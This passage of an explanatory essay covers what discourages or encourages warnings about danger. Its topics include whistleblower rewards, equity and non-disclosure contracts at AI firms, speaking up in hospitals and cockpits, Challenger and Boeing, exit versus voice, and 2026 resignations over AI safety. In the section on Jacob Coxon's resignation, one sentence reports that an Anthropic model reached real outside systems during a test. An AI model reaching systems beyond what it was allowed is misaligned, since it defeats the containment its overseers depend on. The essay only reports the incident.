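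The chance of an award is small. The SEC received about 26,000 tips in 2026, or 400 for each person who received an award. The ratio exaggerates the odds against a serious tipster, since two people sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips in 2025. The SEC also barred five people that year for repeatedly filing frivolous award claims. They had claimed credit for cases that their tips had little or nothing to do with, so the number of people barred does not show how many tips accused someone falsely.

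These programs also don't pay for every serious warning. An engineer who thinks a part may fail can't collect a reward under them unless the company has also lied to investors or defrauded the government.

### Stock options as a reason to stay quiet

Companies often pay employees partly in stock options, which give them the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. Suppose an employee can buy 1,000 shares at $20 each and the price is now $50. Her options are worth $30,000 if she uses them today. If someone exposes a fraud and the price falls by 20 percent, the average fall in Dyck and colleagues' study, the shares are worth $40 and her options $20,000, a third less than before. Options she received when the price was $50 would have no immediate value.

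In *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) found that companies granted more stock options to ordinary staff while misreporting their accounts than they did in other years, and more than similar companies did. Among the companies that misreported, those that granted more options were less likely to face whistleblowing allegations.

The pattern is consistent with managers buying silence, but there are other possible explanations. A fast-growing company that is short of cash may pay staff in options and also be under pressure to inflate its profits. Comparing the same company across years rules out permanent differences between companies, but not a change in its finances that leads to both the options and the inflated profits. Generous companies may also have fewer angry employees, and so fewer allegations. Stronger evidence would come from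 an outside event, such as a new accounting rule, that made options more expensive for honest and dishonest companies alike.

In theory, shares could also encourage reporting, since an owner loses money if managers run the company badly. Dyck and colleagues tested this by treating employees as investors at companies with large option holdings, averaging more than $6,699 per employee. This did not change their results, and investors and their agents still had no detectable advantage in exposing fraud. An employee who owns shares might want the fraud to end without anyone outside the company hearing about it.

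### Contracts that forbid disclosure

A non-disclosure agreement bars an employee from sharing the company's information, and a non-disparagement agreement bars them from criticizing the company, even if the criticism is true. Both can silence people without a lawsuit. Even a clause that a court would refuse to enforce can silence an employee who doesn't know it is unenforceable.

Firms with more to hide may use nondisclosure agreements more, which makes it hard to measure the agreements' effect by comparing firms that use them with firms that don't. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, by Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, instead studies laws in California, Illinois and New Jersey that stopped companies from using these agreements to hide unlawful conduct such as harassment. It compares anonymous Glassdoor reviews of employers before and after the laws, in those states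 and elsewhere. Negative reviews became more common where the laws applied.

However, the laws followed the #MeToo movement, which may have made workers in those states more willing to complain even without the laws. Posting an anonymous review is also much less risky than reporting to a regulator, so the laws could have a smaller effect on whistleblowing than on reviews.

A federal rule already limits such contracts when they would keep people from reporting to the SEC. Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the SEC about a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In the first case under the rule, in 2015, the engineering contractor KBR paid $130,000 for warning witnesses in internal investigations that they could face discipline for discussing the matter without its lawyers' permission. The rule applies even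 if a threat stops no one, and the SEC knew of no employee whom KBR's warning had stopped.

The rule may matter less at present. In *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), the law firm Debevoise suggests that the SEC has given less priority to enforcing it, but still advises companies to check their severance and confidentiality agreements against it. The rule protects only reports to the SEC about securities violations, so it would not protect someone who told a journalist that an AI model was unsafe.

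### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company, and that those who refused could lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, left that spring and refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. After the press coverage, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. OpenAI removed the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and released former employees from them, unless the terms were mutual.

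If Altman is right, nobody lost any shares this way. But departing employees could not have known that, and the agreements could have kept them quiet as long as they believed the threat. The public learned of the terms mainly because some people refused to accept them. Those who signed were not allowed to say so, and outsiders cannot tell how many of them had concerns about safety.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the open letter asking for a right to warn. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". The next month, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements broke the agency's whistleblower rules.

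Frontier AI companies do not usually publish the contracts their staff sign, so outsiders know little about the current terms. Confidentiality duties clearly remain, since OpenAI cited its rules on sensitive information when it fired three safety researchers in 2026. A former employee who may criticize the company but not disclose confidential information can call a model dangerous but cannot show the evidence, so the company can dismiss the warning as opinion.

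The law provides only a partial exception. Sayidali and colleagues, who favor stronger protection, note that California's SB 53 protects safety disclosures only when the risk is catastrophic, which they describe as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would cover any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. It would also ban contracts that force employees to settle such disputes in private arbitration. In August 2026 Congress was still considering Grassley's bill and a similar amendment to the annual defense bill.

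### A witness with shares

The effects of career loss, equity and rewards are easier to compare in one example. Suppose a researcher at an AI company has found a danger signal, her managers have ignored it, and she is deciding whether to tell an outsider under her own name. She holds $2 million in vested equity, and assume that:

- She values getting the danger fixed at $500,000, meaning she would give up that much to bring it about.
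- There is a 40 percent chance that she loses her job, which would cost her $450,000 in pay. Her expected career loss is $180,000.
- If a contract threatens her equity, she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the company takes all of it. Her expected equity loss is $200,000.

She should speak if the chance of being heard, multiplied by $500,000, exceeds her expected loss. The table shows how high that chance must be.

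| What she faces | Expected loss | Chance of being heard that she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Career loss only | $180,000 | 36% |
| Career loss and a threat to her equity | $380,000 | 76% |
| Career loss, with an expected reward of $140,000 | $40,000 | 8% |

The contract more than doubles the chance she needs, even though she thinks the company probably will not carry out the threat. If she were certain that it would not, the chance she needs would fall back to 36 percent, so a believable public promise not to touch vested equity could change her decision. The reward helps even more, but the figure comes from cases of fraud against the government, and she would probably get nothing for reporting a danger.

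Her shares can discourage her even without a contract. If a successful warning would cut the company's value by a tenth, she would lose $200,000 on her shares, and success would be worth only $300,000 to her. She would then need a 60 percent chance of being heard to outweigh the career loss alone. With the threat to her equity as well, her expected loss would be $380,000, more than success is worth to her, so she would stay silent even if she were certain of being heard.

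The result depends most on the value she puts on fixing the danger, and that is also the hardest number to estimate. A colleague with the same shares, contract and career risk who valued the fix at $2 million would need only a 21 percent chance of being heard, even allowing for the fall in the share price. Two people who agree on the evidence and the risks can therefore reasonably make opposite choices.

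## Speaking up about safety in hospitals, aircraft and engineering

People who speak up about safety in hospitals, aircraft and engineering are usually warning of a risk, such as a part that may fail, even if no one has broken a law. They could be wrong. Checking takes time or money now, and the harm may never happen, so colleagues can have honest reasons to carry on.

Safety researchers have studied such warnings for decades. People often give the warning to someone in the same room, so researchers can sometimes watch or listen to them instead of relying on surveys.

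### Hospital units that reported more errors

In the early 1990s Amy Edmondson, later a professor at Harvard Business School, joined a team that was measuring drug errors in hospitals. She expected units with better leaders and teamwork to make fewer errors, but *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) reported that, across eight units, the detected error rate was higher where staff rated their nurse manager and unit more highly. The best units appeared to make more than ten times as many errors as the worst, according to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*.

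Edmondson argued that the detected error rate depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to reveal them. Suppose one unit makes 20 errors and reveals 80 percent of them, while another makes 40 and reveals 5 percent. The records would show 16 errors in the first unit and two in the second, so the safer unit would appear to make eight times as many errors.

To check this, Edmondson had a second researcher, who knew neither her results nor her hypothesis, observe the units and interview their staff. The units differed in how managers treated mistakes. A nurse in a punitive unit said, "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad," according to Harvard Magazine. In the more open units, managers discussed their own mistakes with staff.

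Eight units are a small sample, and nobody knew the true number of errors in any of them. The well-led units might also have had sicker patients who needed more drugs, giving staff more chances to make mistakes. The interviews make Edmondson's explanation more plausible than the others, but they can't show how much of the gap it accounts for.

This research led Edmondson to the idea of psychological safety. She regards it as a property of a small work group, typically four to 20 people, rather than a whole organization. A company with a good average score can therefore still have a frightened team. In a 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, she found that members of psychologically safer teams did more to learn from their work, for example by asking for feedback and discussing errors.

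Ingrid Nembhard and Edmondson then studied status in *Making It Safe* (2006), a survey of 1,440 staff in 23 neonatal intensive care units. Doctors felt safer speaking up than nurses did, and nurses felt safer than respiratory therapists. The differences were smaller in units where the leader invited and appreciated other people's contributions. Edmondson (2013) said in a talk that the researchers threw out the leaders' ratings of themselves because leaders always rate themselves well. The study measured how safe people felt and how much they took part in improving the unit, so it doesn't show how often nurses who saw a danger spoke up.

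### What clinicians say and what they do

*Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals* (Okuyama, Wagner and Bijnen, 2014) reviewed 26 studies. When deciding whether to speak up, staff weighed the risk to the patient and how clear the situation was. They also worried about conflict and looking incompetent, and some doubted that speaking would change anything. Employees elsewhere give much the same reasons for silence, but hospital workers often have only seconds to weigh them.

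When researchers ask about imagined cases, most clinicians say they would speak up. *Silence That Can Be Dangerous* (Schwappach and Gehring, 2014) gave 1,013 nurses and doctors in cancer care short stories about errors and broken rules. Between 74 and 96 percent said they would challenge a supervisor who failed to check a prescription, depending on the details of the story.

Observed behavior is less reassuring. *Trade-offs between voice and silence* describes an anesthesiology simulation in which a senior doctor deliberately created dangerous situations, including giving a fatal drug. The nurses and junior doctors challenged the senior doctor in only a few of them. The comparison with the survey is rough because the participants were different, but the gap resembles the one between predicted and actual behavior in the Amsterdam sensory deprivation experiment.

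People at the bottom of the hierarchy may admit that they would stay silent. In *Speaking up about patient safety concerns*, most of the 118 nursing students surveyed said they would not speak up in a hypothetical situation that they judged realistic and harmful to the patient. More advanced students were less likely than beginners to say they would speak up. Their additional training should have made them better at recognizing danger, so they may have learned in the hospital that speaking up was unwelcome. However, the survey compared different students at one time rather than following the same students through their training.

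Experienced staff speak up more, but many still hold back. The American Association of Critical-Care Nurses' *Cultures of Silence Threaten Patient Safety, Innovation* describes a survey in which clinicians were more willing to speak up than in an earlier one. Still, only 47 percent fully confronted colleagues who broke rules, and only 53 percent did so with those who made mistakes. One of the lead researchers cofounded a company that teaches communication skills, so he has an interest in finding a need for them.

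*Effectiveness of an Immersive Virtual Reality Simulation Speak-Up Training Program* cites research that found East Asian nurses preferred reporting systems to confronting a superior directly. A report filed the next day may prevent another overdose, but it can't replace speaking up while one is happening.

### Silence among aircraft crews

In March 1989 an Air Ontario jet crashed just after takeoff from Dryden, Ontario, killing 24 of the 69 people aboard. Flight attendants and two airline captains travelling as passengers had noticed a build-up on the wings, according to AeroSafety World (2012). The flight attendants were reluctant to tell the pilots.

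Bienefeld and Grote (2012), in *Silence that may kill*, asked 1,751 crew members of a European airline about times when they could have raised a safety concern. On average, they had stayed silent about half the time. The figures below come from the study's tables, as reproduced in the blog post *Speaking Up?* (2017). The first row shows how often each group spoke up, and the other rows show the reasons people gave for staying silent on an occasion they remembered. Many gave more than one reason. A purser is the senior flight attendant.

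| | Captains | First officers | Pursers | Flight attendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoke up (0 = never, 100 = always) | 87 | 31 | 28 | 58 |
| Fear of damaging relationships | 53% | 43% | 15% | 42% |
| Fear of punishment | 0% | 23% | 67% | 81% |
| Futility | 0% | 33% | 23% | 51% |
| Conflict between safety and efficiency | 21% | 14% | 70% | 29% |
| Time pressure | 20% | 11% | 41% | 13% |

Pursers outrank flight attendants but spoke up about half as often, so rank alone does not explain how often people spoke up. Pursers named conflict between safety and efficiency most often, perhaps because they have to get the cabin ready on time and also deal with the pilots.

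Fear of punishment doesn't explain the difference between groups either. Flight attendants gave it as a reason for silence far more often than first officers did, yet they spoke up almost twice as often. The percentages cover only occasions when people kept quiet, so flight attendants may speak up about most things and fall silent mainly when they fear punishment, while first officers may avoid many smaller disagreements to keep the peace in the cockpit. The study covered only one airline and relied on people's memories, so other crews may give different reasons.

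Crews seem to speak up more often in cockpit recordings than in the survey. *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) analyzed transcripts from 172 accidents and found that the crew had spoken up about a hazard in all but two. Part of the difference is that the survey counted concerns, while the study counted flights. A crew that has five chances to raise a concern, and takes each with a probability of 50 percent, will speak up at least once 97 percent of the time. A crew is also more likely to speak up about a mountain it can see ahead than about a vague worry.

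The recordings cover only flights that crashed, so they leave out every flight that a timely warning saved. They show that speaking up is often not enough, but they can't show that it is useless. The researchers argue that airlines should pay more attention to how crew members respond to a warning.

### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone aboard. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks before, another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that this airline had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

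The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting program in 1975. It then asked NASA to run the program because it recognized that pilots would hesitate to trust the agency that could punish them, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 and accepts reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and anyone else involved in a flight.

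According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days, and one may telephone the reporter to clarify details. If the report describes a continuing hazard, NASA sends an alert, without names, to whoever can fix it. After one alert about confusing taxiway markings, Los Angeles airport promised to enlarge and move a painted X. NASA returns the part of the form that carries the reporter's name, which serves as proof of filing, and destroys the original report.

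In return, the FAA promises not to fine a person or suspend their license for a violation they reported. It may still record the violation. The promise applies only if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years;
- the person filed the report within ten days of the violation or of learning about it.

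NASA received about 400 aviation safety reports a month in the early days of its reporting program and 8,841 a month in 2023. It has received more than 2.3 million altogether. In February 2026, airline and air taxi pilots sent 4,695 of the 8,846 reports, and mechanics sent 260.

NASA's system receives so many reports partly because pilots often write about their own mistakes and gain protection by doing so, whereas a company hotline usually asks an employee to accuse someone. The incentive also avoids the volunteer's dilemma that can arise on a hotline, where one person's report can make another's seem unnecessary. A first officer gets no protection from the captain's report, so she has to file her own to be protected.

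The number of reports is weaker evidence of openness than it looks, since some pilots probably file mainly to protect their licenses. Part of the growth also comes from airlines' own safety programs, which now forward reports to NASA electronically. NASA does not verify the reports, as its *ASRS Database Online* warns, and no one can count the accidents that the alerts prevented.

The system is also a poor model for exposing wrongdoing. It gives no immunity for deliberate violations, and once NASA has destroyed the original report, an investigator can't go back to the witness. It collects reports of honest mistakes and hazards, which an organization needs to hear about even when nobody is to blame.

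### The night before the Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, with freezing weather expected before the next morning's space shuttle launch, NASA held a telephone conference with Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets. Two Thiokol engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, feared that the rubber rings in the joints between booster sections would seal too slowly in the cold. Hot gas had leaked past a ring at the coldest launch so far, at 53°F (12°C). Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching in anything colder.

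The presidential commission's 1986 report on the accident describes what followed. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, argued that the data did not show a link between leaks and temperature, since gas had also leaked at a 75°F launch. Another NASA official said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Thiokol asked for a few minutes to discuss the matter privately. Boisjoly and Thompson made their case again and stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. A senior manager then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.

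Four managers, including Lund, agreed to recommend the launch. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign, so his superior in Utah signed instead. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. The NASA officials who made the final launch decision had not heard about the engineers' objection.

The engineers had better evidence than they presented. That night's discussion concentrated on flights with damaged rings, which had taken place in both cool and warm weather. The commission also looked at the undamaged flights. Rings were damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is about one in 300. Leaving out the undamaged flights is the same kind of error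 as studying only whistleblowers who reached the authorities.

Lund and Boisjoly both testified that Thiokol normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that night its engineers had to prove that it was unsafe. The engineers had spoken clearly, to people with the power to act, and before the harm occurred, so a higher reporting rate would not have helped.

### How a deviation becomes normal

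The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records of the booster program. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she concluded that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, and she called the process that led to the disaster the normalization of deviance.

The joint's design allowed no damage to the rings, but in 1981 engineers found some after the shuttle's second flight. They analyzed it and decided that the joint still had a margin of safety, and the shuttle flew again. They then used each safe return as evidence when deciding whether to fly again. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with damage they had already accepted, and so came to accept more. On the last night, Thiokol's engineers were therefore contradicting assessments they had contributed to, with data that NASA's managers found weak.

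If Vaughan is right, the conduct may never become clearly wrong to a witness. An employee who joined the program in 1985 would have learned that some damage was normal, and her colleagues could have shown her the calculations.

Another sociologist, Charles Perrow, objected that Vaughan's explanation substituted culture for power. Some of the commission's evidence supports him. Boisjoly had warned Thiokol's managers in writing in July 1985 that the joint could cause a catastrophe and loss of life. That month Mulloy placed a formal restriction on launches because of the joint, then waived it for every flight that followed. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their recommendation to accommodate a major customer, against their engineers' views.

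The two explanations are compatible. Gradual acceptance explains why a program of careful people kept flying for years with a known fault. It is less convincing for the final night, when the engineers no longer accepted the risk and their managers overruled them.

The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 further supported Vaughan's idea. Foam had broken off the fuel tank on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. But both cases are disasters that investigators examined afterwards. Engineers accept small departures from a design all the time, and most do no harm. To find out how dangerous the habit is, researchers would also have to study programs that accepted similar deviations and never had an accident.

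### Boeing after the 737 MAX

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In 2019 Boeing opened Speak Up, an internal portal for confidential reports about safety, quality and ethics. Congress then ordered an outside review of the company's safety culture. Between March 2023 and February 2024, a panel of experts read more than 4,000 pages of company documents and interviewed more than 250 people at Boeing and the FAA. It published 27 findings in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*.

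Interviewees doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation, partly because managers who decided on pay, promotion and discipline could also investigate safety reports. An employee's own boss might therefore investigate her complaint.

More than 1,000 Boeing employees approve designs or inspect aircraft on the FAA's behalf. Boeing had moved them away from the managers whose work they judge, which the panel thought reduced opportunities for retaliation. But the company could still punish them through their salaries or by choosing them for temporary layoffs.

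Boeing's slogan for its staff was "Seek, Speak & Listen." The panel saw the company pay attention to speaking but little or none to seeking and listening. After the findings came out, chief executive Dave Calhoun urged "all teammates to use their voices to speak up," according to ABC 17 News' *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety ‘gaps,’ fear of retaliation*.

The panel did not publish how many interviewees feared retaliation, and some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. The panel's findings are therefore better evidence of how retaliation could happen than of how often it did. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing alone, in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

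In January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, a plug covering an unused door opening blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. That April, Boeing said employee reports had risen by more than 500 percent since January and called this a sign of progress. It could be, but Boeing faces the same difficulty Edmondson did with her hospital units, because staff may have trusted the portal more or may have seen more defects once everyone was looking for them.

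In September 2025 the FAA proposed to fine Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It said that a Boeing employee had pressed a person who acts for the agency to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, even though that person had already decided that the aircraft did not meet the standards. The alleged pressure came at about the time of the panel's review, so it supports the panel's concern about interference but doesn't show whether Boeing's later changes worked.

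### Which arrangements changed behavior

Strong experimental evidence indicates that people speak up more when the person in charge encourages them to. In a trial published in 2014, Barzallo Salazar and colleagues randomly assigned 55 medical students to assist a surgeon who either encouraged or discouraged speaking up during a simulated operation. The surgeon then made a mistake. Of the encouraged students, 23 of 28 (82 percent) spoke up to prevent it, compared with 8 of 27 (30 percent) of the discouraged students. The trial had no neutral surgeon, so the gap could come mostly from the discouragement. However, the researchers measured what students did rather than what they said they would do.

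The evidence for training whole crews is mixed. Since the early 1980s, airlines have taught crew resource management, which trains crews to share information and junior members to challenge captains. Noort and colleagues found that speaking up and listening changed over the decades in the accident recordings, but only where power distance was low. That change could have causes other than the training, such as new cockpits or younger captains. The result also suggests the same course may do little where people strongly expect juniors to defer.

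Okuyama and colleagues found some hospital studies in which training improved speaking up. Lainidi, Kheddache Jendeby and colleagues (2023), in *An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare*, describe the accumulated results of such programs as disappointing and blame unsupportive professional and organizational cultures. Teaching a nurse what to say to a surgeon, for example, doesn't change how the surgeon responds. Three years after that review, *‘If You Don't Speak Up, It Will Eat You Up’* still describes speaking up as hard to produce despite sustained efforts.

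Some hospitals have therefore tried clearer rules about whom to tell next. *Implementation and survey evaluation of a new safety concern escalation pathway* concluded that communication training alone is insufficient and that a simple chart of the steps appeared to help nursing teams. The evidence came from a voluntary staff survey, so it better supports the claim that staff liked the chart than the claim that they raised more concerns.

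NASA's system has received very many actual reports, but there is no comparison group to show how many of them pilots would have sent without immunity. Boeing's portal has the same problem on a smaller scale. To measure the effect of such a channel, a company needs a count of hazards that does not depend on anyone speaking up. Inspectors could examine a random sample of finished work, for example, and check how many of the defects employees had already reported.

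## Leaving or speaking up

An employee whose warnings go nowhere can keep trying, give up, or resign. Resigning may be easier than a long fight with her managers, and it ends her part in work she objects to. But the company loses one of its critics, and outsiders may never learn why she left.

### Hirschman's argument

Hirschman (1970), in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, argued that when an organization declines, managers can tell from people leaving (exit) that something is wrong, but not what it is. They learn more when people speak up (voice), but speaking up takes effort and can get the speaker into trouble.

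Hirschman worried mainly that easy exit weakens voice, because the people who care most about quality tend to leave first. His examples included Nigeria's railways and American public schools. Losing dissatisfied users did not force either to improve, and the users who would have complained most had already left.

The same can happen in a company. Suppose a team of ten has five outspoken members, who would each object to a bad plan 40 percent of the time, and five quiet ones, who would each object 10 percent of the time. If they decide independently, 95 percent of bad plans will draw at least one objection. If the five outspoken members leave and quiet people replace them, the figure falls to 65 percent.

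But Hirschman also thought the possibility of exit makes voice more effective, since managers have a reason to listen to someone who could leave. People who can leave easily may therefore complain less often but get more attention when they do.

Loyalty makes people slower to leave and more likely to stay and fight. Giving up a lot to join has a similar effect, but it takes longer. Writing about immigrants to the United States, Hirschman argued that people who have made such sacrifices put off admitting that anything is wrong with what they joined, but speak up with unusual force once they can no longer deny the problem.

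Later researchers added a fourth response, neglect. Rusbult and Zembrodt (1983) found it in romantic relationships, where it means passively letting things get worse. At work it means coming in late, putting in less effort or making more mistakes. These researchers also use "loyalty" to mean waiting quietly for things to improve, whereas Hirschman expected loyalty to encourage people to speak up.

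### Whether people with other options speak up less

*Impact of Exchange Variables on Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect* (Rusbult, Farrell and colleagues, 1988) tested three influences on how employees respond to problems: how satisfied they had been with the job, how much they had invested in it, and how good their alternatives were. Investment meant things they would lose by leaving, such as seniority or an unvested pension.

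In the first of three studies, 128 students imagined working for a supervisor who had begun to give arbitrary instructions. A good job offer elsewhere raised their average inclination to leave from 2.44 to 5.65 on a nine-point scale, and their inclination to speak up from 6.21 to 6.75. If people with an easy way out simply left instead of speaking up, the inclination to speak up should have fallen.

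The second study surveyed 473 unionized employees of a communications company. Those with better alternatives to their jobs were again more inclined both to leave and to speak up. Employees who had invested more in their jobs were also somewhat more inclined to speak up, but satisfaction made no detectable difference. Satisfaction did encourage speaking up in Rusbult and Lowery's *When Bureaucrats Get the Blues*, an analysis of a 1979 survey of federal employees, so its effect is less consistent.

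The three influences together accounted for 34 percent of the variation in employees' inclination to leave, but only 8 percent of the variation in their inclination to speak up. A 1989 study by Michael Withey and William Cooper also found that speaking up was hard to predict. Knowing that an employee is unhappy and has a better offer is therefore a fair guide to whether she will leave, but a poor one to whether she will complain first.

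The third study came closest to measuring behavior. Eighty students worked in a simulated newsroom for a supervisor whose feedback grew harsher, then chose one of four memos to send him. If they switched to another task, half could expect good pay and half poor pay.

| Memo the student chose | Good alternative (40 students) | Poor alternative (40 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Asked to transfer (exit) | 16 | 8 |
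| Asked for changes (voice) | 11 | 12 |
| Stuck with the task (loyalty) | 6 | 7 |
| Admitted to losing enthusiasm (neglect) | 7 | 13 |

Having a good alternative doubled the number of students who asked to leave but had almost no effect on the number who asked for changes. The students with good alternatives had again said they were more inclined to speak up, so their choices did not match their answers. But each student could send only one memo, so anyone who might have both complained and left had to choose.

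These results count against the idea that having somewhere else to work makes employees less likely to speak up. They don't test Hirschman's claim about what happens to an organization after its critics leave, since the survey covered only people who still worked there.

### People who stop speaking before they leave

In *Quitting before leaving*, Burris, Detert and Chiaburu (2008) studied employees who had detached themselves from the organization but had not yet resigned. They treated Hirschman's loyalty as psychological attachment to the organization and his exit as detachment from it, and found that detachment made employees less likely to speak up.

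*Psychological detachment and voice* (2012), a summary on the blog From the pages, describes a study that measured detachment by whether employees intended to leave. This intention helped explain why employees' views of their boss affected how much they spoke up to superiors. An abusive boss may make an employee want to leave, and once she expects to go, she has less reason to risk an argument over something she won't have to live with. Emotional commitment to the organization did not predict voice. This is evidence against Hirschman's view that loyalty strengthens voice, at least when researchers measure loyalty as commitment.

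Rusbult's communications employees showed the opposite pattern, with those more inclined to leave slightly more inclined to speak up (a correlation of 0.21). The studies may conflict because they counted different things. Rusbult's measure of voice covered going to a union or blowing the whistle as well as talking to a supervisor, and an employee who is planning to leave may prefer a union grievance to another talk with her boss. Some employees may also decide to leave because nobody listened to them, in which case silence partly causes their wish to leave.

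Hirschman's claim therefore holds up better for people who have decided to leave than for people who could leave. An AI researcher with three job offers may be quite willing to argue with her managers, but less so once she has accepted one. The company may then stop hearing her criticism weeks or months before she leaves.

### What a departure tells outsiders

People leave jobs for many reasons, so a resignation is weak evidence of danger unless the person explains it. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 employees, and 50 people leave each one every year for ordinary reasons. Safety concerns drive out another 5 a year at the careful company and another 50 at the reckless one. An outsider thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a particular company is the reckless one. If she learns that a randomly chosen employee left it this year, her estimate should rise to about 31 percent, or to about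 71 percent if she also learns that the employee left over safety concerns.

| What the outsider hears | Such departures at the careful company | At the reckless company | Her estimate that it is reckless |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person leaves because of safety concerns and says so | 5 | 50 | 71% |
| The person is free to criticize and mentions no safety concern | 50 | 50 | 20% |
| A contract forbids criticism, so nobody explains | 55 | 100 | 31% |

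The example assumes that everyone who leaves over safety says so if allowed, so she learns nothing from a quiet departure when people are free to talk. When a contract silences everyone, each departure should worry her a little, because it might be one of the 50. Such a contract therefore keeps her from reaching the 71 percent estimate for a reckless company, but makes a careful company look worse than it would if its staff could speak.

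OpenAI's departures in 2024 show how much a departing employee's explanation matters. In May Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led its research on controlling future AI systems, resigned within days of each other. Sutskever wrote that he was confident the company would build safe AI, while Leike wrote that safety had taken second place to products. Outsiders could not have learned of this difference from the resignations alone. The silence of others who left is hard to interpret because of OpenAI's exit agreements.

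A public resignation combines exit and voice. Hirschman noticed this in the hippies of the 1960s, who withdrew from ordinary society so conspicuously that he thought their departure "closer to voice" than that of earlier pioneers. The pioneers left private situations and stopped caring what happened there once they had moved. A researcher who thinks her company may cause a catastrophe would be in danger whether or not she worked there, so she has a reason to keep trying to change the company after she leaves.

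### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which an AI model learns from huge amounts of data. He moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2026, partly because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, and resigned on 8 September. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*.

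Coxon's thread described his colleagues' beliefs rather than any particular test or incident. He said that people building AI sincerely thought it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded measured in the press admitted their fear in private. He thought Anthropic's safety efforts were sincere, but that no company could responsibly develop AI that surpasses humans unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down.

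Another Anthropic researcher had left earlier in 2026 to write poetry and warned that the world was in danger, according to reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. Coxon's warning was more useful to outsiders because other insiders could confirm or deny what he said about their beliefs.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied almost immediately that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He put the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade at more than 10 percent. He said Anthropic was trying its best but was not on track to solve alignment for superintelligence (insider.gr, *Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους*). Several other colleagues also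 endorsed Coxon's concerns while keeping their jobs (Curi, 2026, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*).

These endorsements give outsiders evidence that the resignation could not, because people who resign over safety are probably among the most worried and their views may not be typical. Hubinger had stayed, and he had a professional interest in saying that his own field was going well. But Anthropic also attracts people who already take such dangers seriously, so agreement among its staff is weaker evidence than agreement among people with different starting views. Outsiders also cannot check a 10 percent estimate.

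*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes what followed Coxon's resignation. The next day, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in which one of its models had reached real outside systems during a test. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and promised outside evaluators access to Anthropic's systems. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match that promise. On 25 September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models.

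Coxon's resignation went viral and may have affected the timing of Amodei's essay, but there is no good evidence that it changed what the companies would eventually have done. Amodei had already signed a statement in July saying that the industry might need a way to buy time, and the companies were disclosing new security incidents throughout September. In Congress, Republican senators blocked attempts to speed up two AI safety bills, so the government intervention Coxon wanted did not come that month.

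### The case for staying

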